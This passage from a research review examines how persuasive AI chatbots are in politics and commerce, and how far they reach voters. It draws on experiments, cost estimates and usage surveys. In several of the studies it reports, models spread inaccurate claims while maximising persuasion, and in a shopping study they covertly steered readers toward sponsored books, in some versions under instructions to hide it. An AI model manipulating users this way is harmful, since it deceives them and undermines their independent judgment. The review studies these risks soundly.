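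Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The paper reports the advantage of conversation as 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, though 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. Conversation was about one and a half times as persuasive as a short text. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

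The other changes had these average effects:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion training, two open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Instruction to argue from information | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training (projected) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
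| Personalization | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model as a judge:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how far each person moved.
2. They trained a reward model to predict that movement from the conversation so far.
3. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

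Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain. Using a reward model to select replies helped most with Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that this raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That increase matches the study's headline gain of "as much as 51%". The average gain was about 32% for the two open models and 6% for the commercial ones, whose replies may have been too similar for selection to help much.

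A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its developer's ordinary training did. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalization in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and explanation into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included nine further facts such as age and party, and gave the same data to the reward model. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. The average gain was only about 5% of the effect the same models achieved without personalization.

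Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose a campaign has two arguments, each of which moves the average voter by 8 points. If both move everybody by 8, a voter's profile is useless. But if the first moves half the voters by 10 points and the rest by 6, and the second does the reverse, a campaign that always picks the better argument for each voter gains 10 points instead of 8. The small gain in the British experiments suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments, which is how Hackenburg and colleagues interpret it. It could also mean that age, party and a stated opinion are poor predictors of which argument will work, or that the models made poor use of them.

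### More facts, and more false ones

Of the eight instructions given to the model in the British experiments, the most persuasive was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, or 27%. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

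Hackenburg and colleagues then counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per additional claim. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all versions of the experiment. But the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model that gives more facts may also write more or sound more confident, and either could explain part of the link.

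The contests between AI and human persuaders support the same explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, participants thought its arguments were weaker and said they had learned less, but they found it no less empathetic or enjoyable to talk to.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the *Science* study, a search-enabled model scored every claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model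 made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

False claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether false claims persuade. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive, which is better evidence.

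To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on each one's combination of AI model, training, instructions and personalization. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1. They contained 22.5 claims each, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

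The loss of accuracy may have been a weakness of models from 2024 and early 2025. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the *Science* study, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This result covers one model at one time, but it shows that a chatbot can make many factual claims and still be mostly accurate. Fact-checking would offer little protection against such a chatbot if it selected true facts that favoured one side, since the slanted history summaries shifted readers' views even though they were accurate.

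### Why other experiments disagree

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little benefit from either feature. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and another on teachers' political views in the classroom, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

- It wrote a single generic message.
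- It wrote a single message that used the participant's personal traits and beliefs.
- It argued directly with the participant over six turns.
- It held a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change their minds.

Attitudes typically moved by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the direct conversation clearly outperformed the generic message. The interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

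Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each experiment held constant. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were similar in all four versions, so the conversation mainly added the experience of replying and getting an answer. In the British experiments, a nine-minute conversation could also include many facts that didn't fit in a 200-word message. Conversation may therefore be more persuasive mostly because people will sit through more material when they can reply. The motivational interview, which had plenty of interaction but no new information, fits this explanation.

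The American experiments could also have missed a gain as large as the British one. A 41–52% increase on a 3-point effect is 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. A 5% gain from personalization would be 0.15 points, far too small for them to detect.

None of these experiments showed some participants the transcript of another person's conversation, which would be a better test of interaction. Those participants would get the same facts at the same length, but with replies to somebody else's objections.

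**The best-known evidence for personalization is weaker than it first appeared.** In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would come to agree more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have it. When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

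The article originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated gain in the odds is still 49%, but its 95% range runs from −3% to +128%. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment can't distinguish a large benefit from almost none, and it doesn't contradict the small British estimate.

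The debate format could still have made personal data more useful. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its argument carefully, whereas a model that offers 25 facts may include the right one by luck. Participants also defended a randomly assigned side, and in every version except the one with personalized GPT-4, they tended to end up more convinced of it. The result therefore partly reflects how well an opponent counteracted people's own arguments, which is different from persuading someone who is just chatting.

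*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on personalization as conflicting. It cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive. The outcomes in that study included how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they were willing to pay or donate (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026), but people can find a message appealing without changing their opinion. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used personalization, so there is also little evidence to pool.

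### When asking for facts backfires

Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to use information that had worked best in Britain. They compared it with a plain instruction to persuade, on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. These are the results from November 2025, as the change in the share of people who took the model's side:

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
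|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Across all the models, the instruction to use information made no clear difference. The fall for GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive in August, dropping from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The smaller differences for the other models are less certain.

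Chen and colleagues also used a model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. People moved further in conversations where the AI suggested concrete actions, such as signing a petition, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with how far people moved. But an AI may suggest a petition only once someone has begun to agree, so we can't tell from these ratings what caused people to move.

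The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if facts matter most when people don't already know them. Many of the 707 British issues were probably unfamiliar, while most Americans have heard arguments about the minimum wage. Newer models may also supply plenty of facts without being prompted to, since the chatbot in the November conversations typically wrote 757 words. The number of facts explains persuasion well for the models in the British study, but it may not for every model and issue.

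### Chatbots that sell

A shopping assistant can influence people without debating politics, and companies have an obvious reason to use one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

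| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

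The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference by itself, but sponsored choices rose sharply when the model was instructed to persuade. Applying the usual persuasion-rate formula to the persuasive and neutral chats gives 34.4 ÷ 73.2, or 47%, which means the instructions led nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one. This rate is far above those for elections, but few of these readers can have felt strongly about a book they had just seen in a list. The experiment also didn't test a search page with persuasive descriptions, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on conversation.

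The models promoted sponsored books partly by making unsponsored ones less attractive, either adding warnings and caveats to their descriptions or describing them flatly. These two techniques were the most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. Fitting the description to the reader's stated tastes was also positively associated with that choice. The models' use of these techniques depended on how each conversation went, so the associations may partly reflect which readers were easier to influence.

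The labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors but didn't recognise the chatbot's arguments as advertising. A clearer warning may do more, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect.

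After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so they evidently cared little about which book they chose. A model might have much less influence over someone's choice of mortgage or medical treatment.

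### What months of use might change

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions with a chatbot that had no previous contact with the participant. An assistant that someone has used for two years may have information about their money troubles, their health and which relatives they trust. This could affect when it raises a subject as well as which argument it makes. For example, it could bring up rent control on the day a landlord raises the rent. The British experiments gave models an opinion and some demographic facts, so their small estimate is weak evidence about this kind of personalization.

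Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile of the participant from a long survey, and a third had no information about the participant. Changes over the week in how close participants felt to the chatbot, and in how competent and useful they found it, came mainly from repeated contact rather than personalization. Personalization did affect how participants shared information and sought advice.

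This suggests that familiarity can develop without a profile, although five days is a short time and nobody was trying to change participants' politics. The trial was also designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would have missed a gain as small as the one in the British experiments.

Greater trust could make each later conversation more persuasive. In the Canadian election experiment, the views of people who trusted AI more shifted further. But users can also lose that trust. When the book experiment's researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points after the persuasive chats and by only 1.2 after an ordinary search. A company that sells through a trusted assistant may therefore have more influence until users learn of the sponsorship, and then lose more of it.

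Long-term users may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants were most satisfied with a chatbot that represented their political side and shared their view, and were more willing to have similar conversations again. The same preference drives polarization in the model of American cable news.

Most persuasion experiments would miss the effect of such agreement, because they measure how far a chatbot moves people towards a position it was told to promote. Someone who already rates their support for a policy at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points further, however often a chatbot agrees. That person might still become more certain, less willing to listen to opponents or harder for the next campaign to persuade.

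## Reach: who meets the message at all

Outside a paid study, people have to choose to talk to a chatbot, and few have a reason to discuss an election with a campaign's software. A persuasive chatbot's effect on an election may therefore depend more on how many people talk to it than on how much it changes their views.

### Receiving and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in, and then either accepts it or doesn't. The share of a population that changes its mind is the share that receives the message multiplied by the share of those recipients who accept it.

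A rollout estimate reflects both reach and persuasion, because it averages in people who could get a channel but never watched it. In a survey experiment, researchers pay people to take part, so nearly all of them see the message and the result measures only how much it persuades them.

Zaller also argued that the two steps tend to work against each other. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to reject those they disagree with, while people who pay little attention would be easier to persuade but seldom hear the argument. A paid experiment shows the argument to both groups. Multiplying its average effect by the size of a real audience could therefore overstate the total effect, because people who encounter the message on their own may be harder to persuade than the average participant.

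### What a persuaded voter costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the combined cost of both steps. They first measured acceptance in two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 participants.

The first experiment, in December 2024, concerned lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described able students who could not afford college. Others discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. Attitudes, measured as the average of three five-point ratings, shifted by 0.363 points with the chatbot and 0.349 with the teacher's video. More than half of each effect remained five weeks later, at 0.206 and 0.196 points. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself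 as an AI or posed as another participant.

Three minutes is long for a political advertisement, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They covered college fees, transgender people's use of public restrooms and the case *against* a $15 minimum wage. The chatbot was the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The advertisements and the chatbot raised the share of supporters by almost the same amount. On the five-point scale, the advertisements did better by 0.059 points, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot typically wrote 281 words, less than half as many as the models that beat an advertisement in the team's August 2025 experiment. Longer conversations and better models may explain why the later result was different.

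To turn these effects into a cost per person persuaded, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching one person by the share of those reached who change their minds. They started from support for the lower fees, which was about 13 percentage points higher right after either treatment and about 5 points higher a month later.

For advertisements, the calculation runs as follows:

1. People in a survey have to watch the video, while viewers at home may look away. The team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive on YouTube, in an advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.
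2. The team used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05.
3. Practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand views in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents a view.
4. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

For chatbots, the team ran real recruitment drives, some through advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The first drive cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. That is $3.63 per conversation, plus about 5 cents to run the model.

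| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel (Prolific) | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but the assumptions heavily favour it. The calculation assumes that an advertisement keeps 1% of its survey effect, and it uses the higher of two price estimates for advertising. It assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect, even with someone who typed one message and left. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert estimated, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. At the prices Google quotes, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, it would cost between $5 and $16 even with the 1% assumption. Chen and colleagues call the calculation a bounding exercise, and it is best read as comparing a best case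 for chatbots with a near-worst case for advertisements. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a fee policy a month later. Changing a vote for president would cost far more by either method.

Chen and colleagues concluded that scale was the main obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, where a gain of 0.05 percentage points would yield 21,000 votes.

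Their own figures make the obstacle look smaller than that. If the Meta response rate held across 130 million adults, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Those votes equal 0.044% of the people who saw the invitation, close to the 0.05% assumed for a video. But the extrapolation rests on 73 conversations, and the first people to respond are probably the most willing. The invitation also came from a university, and universities tend to get more responses than other senders. A campaign can show the same person a second video, but someone who ignored one invitation to chat will probably ignore the next.

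The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with the same conclusion, according to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026). Models have become more persuasive in the meantime. The team's later experiments found an immediate effect of about 20 points on the same policy, up from 13. If the whole gain lasted a month, the cost of a persuaded voter would fall by about a third, but 99 people in 100 would still never reply.

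### Would people talk to a campaign's chatbot?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain how they would feel about such an invitation. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk. The description randomly varied whether they would talk to a person or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade them. They answered on scales from 1 to 7:

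| Effect of a chatbot instead of a person | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Wish to avoid the campaign in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People disliked the idea of a campaign chatbot but said they were just as willing to talk to one as to a person. Average willingness was 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, only a little below the middle of the scale. Together with the response to the Meta advertisement, these averages suggest that stated willingness is a poor guide to what people do when an invitation interrupts them. Equal stated willingness to talk to chatbots and people is therefore weak evidence that campaigns could replace people with chatbots.

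The $48 to $74 figure leaves out damage to the organisation's reputation. For every person who talks to the chatbot, about a hundred see the invitation and never reply, and they might still think a little worse of the campaign. A short advertisement may annoy people less than a written description of who is behind the chatbot and what they want, but European, British and American rules are moving towards requiring that disclosure.

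In Britain, however, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to a chatbot, relative to a human campaigner, than other people did. The American estimate was in the same direction but could be due to chance. If the British result held in practice, chatbots could reach some of the people who turn canvassers away, and in Zaller's account inattentive people are the easiest to persuade.

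### The case that attention is the limit

The low response to campaign chatbots fits a broader argument against alarm about AI in elections. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the main bottleneck is attention. AI makes political content cheaper to produce, but voters have limited time, and a new message has to compete with entertainment and a campaign's other political messages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* similarly argues that AI makes false stories cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI, and lasting changes in opinion to remain hard to produce at scale.

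Paying for a lot of exposure doesn't seem to help much either. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, in which the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in American general elections is zero. They also cite an eight-month campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each, with minimal impact. Because people prefer sources they agree with, those whom a chatbot persuades in a paid experiment might never open it at home.

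This is strong evidence about messages that voters did not ask for, but weaker evidence about a source they choose and return to. People chose to tune in to Fox News, NTV and Father Coughlin, and all three had detectable effects on voting. A campaign's chatbot resembles the advertisements, whereas an assistant that people already use for recipes and homework is more like a channel they choose to tune in to.

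Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, and they rely on the finding by Chen, Kalla and others that chatbots were no more persuasive than advertisements. The age of this evidence doesn't refute the argument about attention. But if people now bring their political questions to a chatbot, whoever controls its answers doesn't have to buy their attention. The strength of this reply depends on how many people do so.

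### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The most direct measure comes from Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, carried out from 12 to 18 October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. About half of adults used chatbots for something, so roughly one user in seven was asking about the election. The Fingerlakes1.com report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists what they wanted. Multiplying by 8% gives the share of all adults:

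| Purpose | Share of election users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' positions | 76% | 6% |
| Checking something they had heard or read | 71% | 6% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | 5% |
| Suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | 40% | 3% |
| How to register or vote | 40% | 3% |

The middle column is based on 427 people and has a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. Use was higher among adults under 50 (11%) than among older adults (4%).

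Surveys with broader questions produce larger numbers. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that about 56% of adults never use chatbots to learn about politics, so more than two-fifths do at least occasionally. In the same poll, 63% were uncomfortable with the idea of using one to decide whom to vote for. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, of whom 15% thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. That is nearly twice the share in Pew's October survey, though the two polls covered different populations and the May poll measured intentions.

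Among voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress, only 9% expected to use a chatbot. They were also less likely than other voters to expect to use news articles, candidates' websites or any other source in the poll. This is the pattern Zaller described, and it limits how much a chatbot could influence a close race, since most of the people it reached would already have chosen a party.

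Few Americans get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of Americans use chatbots for news, up from 6% in 2024. The newest figures are in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), published on 7 December 2026, a month after the election. They show that 15% get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do and 1% prefer chatbots to other sources. Pew carried out that survey in August, so it doesn't cover the last weeks of the campaign, when interest in the election was probably highest.

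Caucus AI compares this with the early internet. The share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4% in 1996 to 18% in 2000 and 29% in 2004. Chatbots may not follow the same curve, but the comparison is a reason not to treat 8% as a ceiling. Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates of Fox News's effect also grew severalfold over its first decade, partly because its audience grew.

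NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races that the press barely covered. But *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published the day before the election, reports that some chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

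A chatbot's answers may have the most influence in minor races, because few voters have settled views of the candidates. Simon and Altay also allow that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. The chatbot would reach few voters in such a race, but a small number of votes decides the outcome.

### Claude conversations during the 2026 primaries

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy, instead used records of actual conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic samples and anonymises conversations, labels each by topic and type of output, and publishes the totals by month and state.

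Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations, which put the topic 66th out of 189, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of those conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or a summary, and only 3% produced advice or a recommendation.

That 3% seems to conflict with the Pew survey, in which 40% of election users had looked for suggestions on how to choose. Much of the gap probably arises because the survey counts people and the Claude data counts conversations. Someone who has twenty political conversations and asks for advice in one of them counts fully in the survey, but only one in twenty of their conversations counts as advice in the Claude data. The Claude data also includes people asking about policy with no vote in mind, months before the general election. And it classifies conversations by what Claude produced,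 so a user who asked for a recommendation and got a neutral comparison would count as having received an analysis. The low share of advice doesn't rule out influence, since the accurate but slanted history summaries in Karell's experiment contained no recommendations and still shifted readers' views.

Free Systems then used the election calendar as a natural experiment. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and Anthropic reported April and May figures for the eight that had enough political conversations. In those eight, the political share of conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%. In 22 states that voted later, it barely changed. Subtracting the second change from the first, as with Ashby and Brook, gives a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%, due to the primaries. The share of conversations about tax fell by twice as much, from 0.34% to 0.14%, after the April filing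 deadline.

With only eight states, one unusual place could produce such a result, so Free Systems ran several checks:

- Leaving out the comparison states that voted in June, where interest might already have been rising in May, made little difference.
- Geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation showed no similar increase.
- Of the 210 topics in the data, only two rose more in the May states relative to the others. If primaries had no effect, politics would rank that high about once in 70 tries.

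The rise is probably real, and the estimate may be too low. In states with May primaries, Google searches for "primary election" were already climbing in April. Some of the extra conversations would then fall in the baseline month, and the subtraction would remove them.

Free Systems also tried to forecast political conversations during the November midterms. Oregon had the highest primary turnout of the May states, about 37% of adults, and the largest rise in political conversations. If the whole country responded to the midterms as Oregon did to its primary, politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations, though one state is weak evidence for a national forecast.

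The study has narrower limits too. Claude's users mostly come for work and study, and people who bring political questions to ChatGPT or Gemini may behave differently. The data count conversations rather than people, so it is unclear whether many voters asked one question each or a few enthusiasts asked dozens. The data also cover only the first of Zaller's steps. An election made people more likely to ask a chatbot about politics, which is evidence about who receives the answers but not about who accepts them. A reader commenting on the article suggested that answers might influence people more if they sought them out. That is plausible, but the experiments with paid participants can't test it.

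### Finding an audience and already having one

Almost all of what a campaign spends on a conversation goes to finding someone to talk to. In the unpaid Meta recruitment, that took $3.63 of every $3.68. A company whose chatbot people already use spends only the remaining 5 cents, on computing. If we keep the assumption that 5% of those who talk are persuaded, that comes to $1 per persuaded voter instead of $74. Even $1 overstates the extra cost, because the user would have asked the question anyway and the company would have paid to answer it.

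According to the Pew Research Center (2026), about a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, including 12% who do so several times a day and 4% who do so almost constantly. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with politics, and a chatbot that brought up an election while helping with a recipe would soon attract attention, as Grok did when it raised South Africa in unrelated conversations. A provider that wanted to persuade people unnoticed would therefore have to limit itself to those who asked about politics.

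If the answers given to the 8% who used chatbots for election information had all moved them by 2.1 percentage points, as the pro-Harris chatbot moved its participants, the national shift would have been about 0.17 points. That is close to the 0.19 points DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated for Fox News in 2000. The calculation is generous because it assumes that every provider leans the same way, that nothing fades before election day and that a slanted answer persuades as well as six minutes of open argument. The effect per user is therefore probably too high, but the share of people using chatbots this way could grow within a few years.

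A provider also faces limits that a campaign does not. Users choose the subject, can compare answers with another company's chatbot, and may leave if they discover a slant. The provider could then lose customers who pay it for other things, whereas a campaign that annoys people with a chatbot loses some goodwill. These limits matter less to a government that controls its country's providers. Nyhan and colleagues are otherwise sceptical, but they expect some of the largest political effects where states control AI development, because a regime could build its preferred account of events into the technology.

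Search engines extend an AI provider's reach to people who never open a chatbot. Caucus AI reports a poll in which 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Google puts AI summaries above many of its results, so some of those voters would read AI-written text about a candidate without choosing to consult an AI. It is unclear how many political searches produce a summary, and reading a few sentences is much less exposure than having a conversation.

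## Whether the historical estimates carry over, premise by premise

The argument that AI could shift elections as much as earlier media did has six premises:

1. New media shifted votes by measurable amounts.
2. A conversation with an AI moves a person at least as much as exposure to those media did.
3. Enough people have such conversations.
4. The conversations push people in the same direction.
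5. The effects last until people vote, or accumulate.
6. Rivals don't cancel them.

If all six premises hold, AI could shift elections by a similar amount or more. The conditions on AI multiply together, so a large audience can make up for a small effect per person, but an effect that has faded by election day won't change the result, however many people it reached.

### Effects on people who are exposed

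The historical premise is the most secure. Studies using two different research designs found that Fox News raised the Republican vote, and broadcasters in Russia and 1930s America also shifted votes. This evidence shows that a new medium can shift votes, but it doesn't establish that new media usually do, because researchers mostly studied media that arrived suddenly and had distinctive content, and the estimate for MSNBC was about zero.

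An AI conversation probably moves vote intention two or three times as much as a single political advertisement. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) provides the best benchmark for an advertisement. Its 59 experiments, run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, randomly assigned 34,000 Americans to watch current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intention by 0.7 pp, though the effect on vote intention could be due to chance. (The later *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the article, none of which changes a conclusion.) The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots moved vote intention by 2.1 and 1.4 pp.

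A small average effect could hide large effects on a few people, and a chatbot might learn to target them. Coppock and colleagues found very little difference in effects between Democrats and Republicans, battleground and safe states, attack and promotional ads, or early and late stages of the campaign. This fits the small gain from personalization in the British chatbot experiments.

Regular viewing of a news channel is a harder standard to meet. The two chatbots' net persuasion rates, about 4.2% and 2.3%, are near the bottom of the 3 to 8% range for Fox News when viewers are defined broadly. But the Fox News effect appeared in election results, up to four years after people started watching, while the chatbots' effect appeared in survey answers within minutes. The premise is therefore plausible for what people say right after a conversation, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for votes.

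### Audience and direction

The 8% of American adults who used chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms are enough to matter in a very close election. Campaigns have more trouble starting their own conversations with voters, because few people accept the invitation. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

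Rival campaigns' chatbots push in opposite directions by design. A common direction is more likely among general-purpose assistants, because their developers train them on similar text. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested how readily four open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, came round to a user's position:

| Whose position, or which position | Adopted after one turn | Adopted after five turns |
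|---|---|---|
| Left-wing users | 48.2% | 81.9% |
| Radical-right users | 8.8% | 18.6% |
| Arguments for progressive positions | 40.3% | 68.4% |
| Arguments for conservative positions | 7.3% | 26.7% |

The political ordering was much the same in all four models, so the lean probably doesn't come from one developer's choices. But these figures measure how much users sway the models, so they don't establish the effect on users that the argument about elections depends on. A model that agrees with left-wing users and resists right-wing ones might push both groups to the left. Or it might only make left-wing users more certain and send right-wing users to an assistant they like better.

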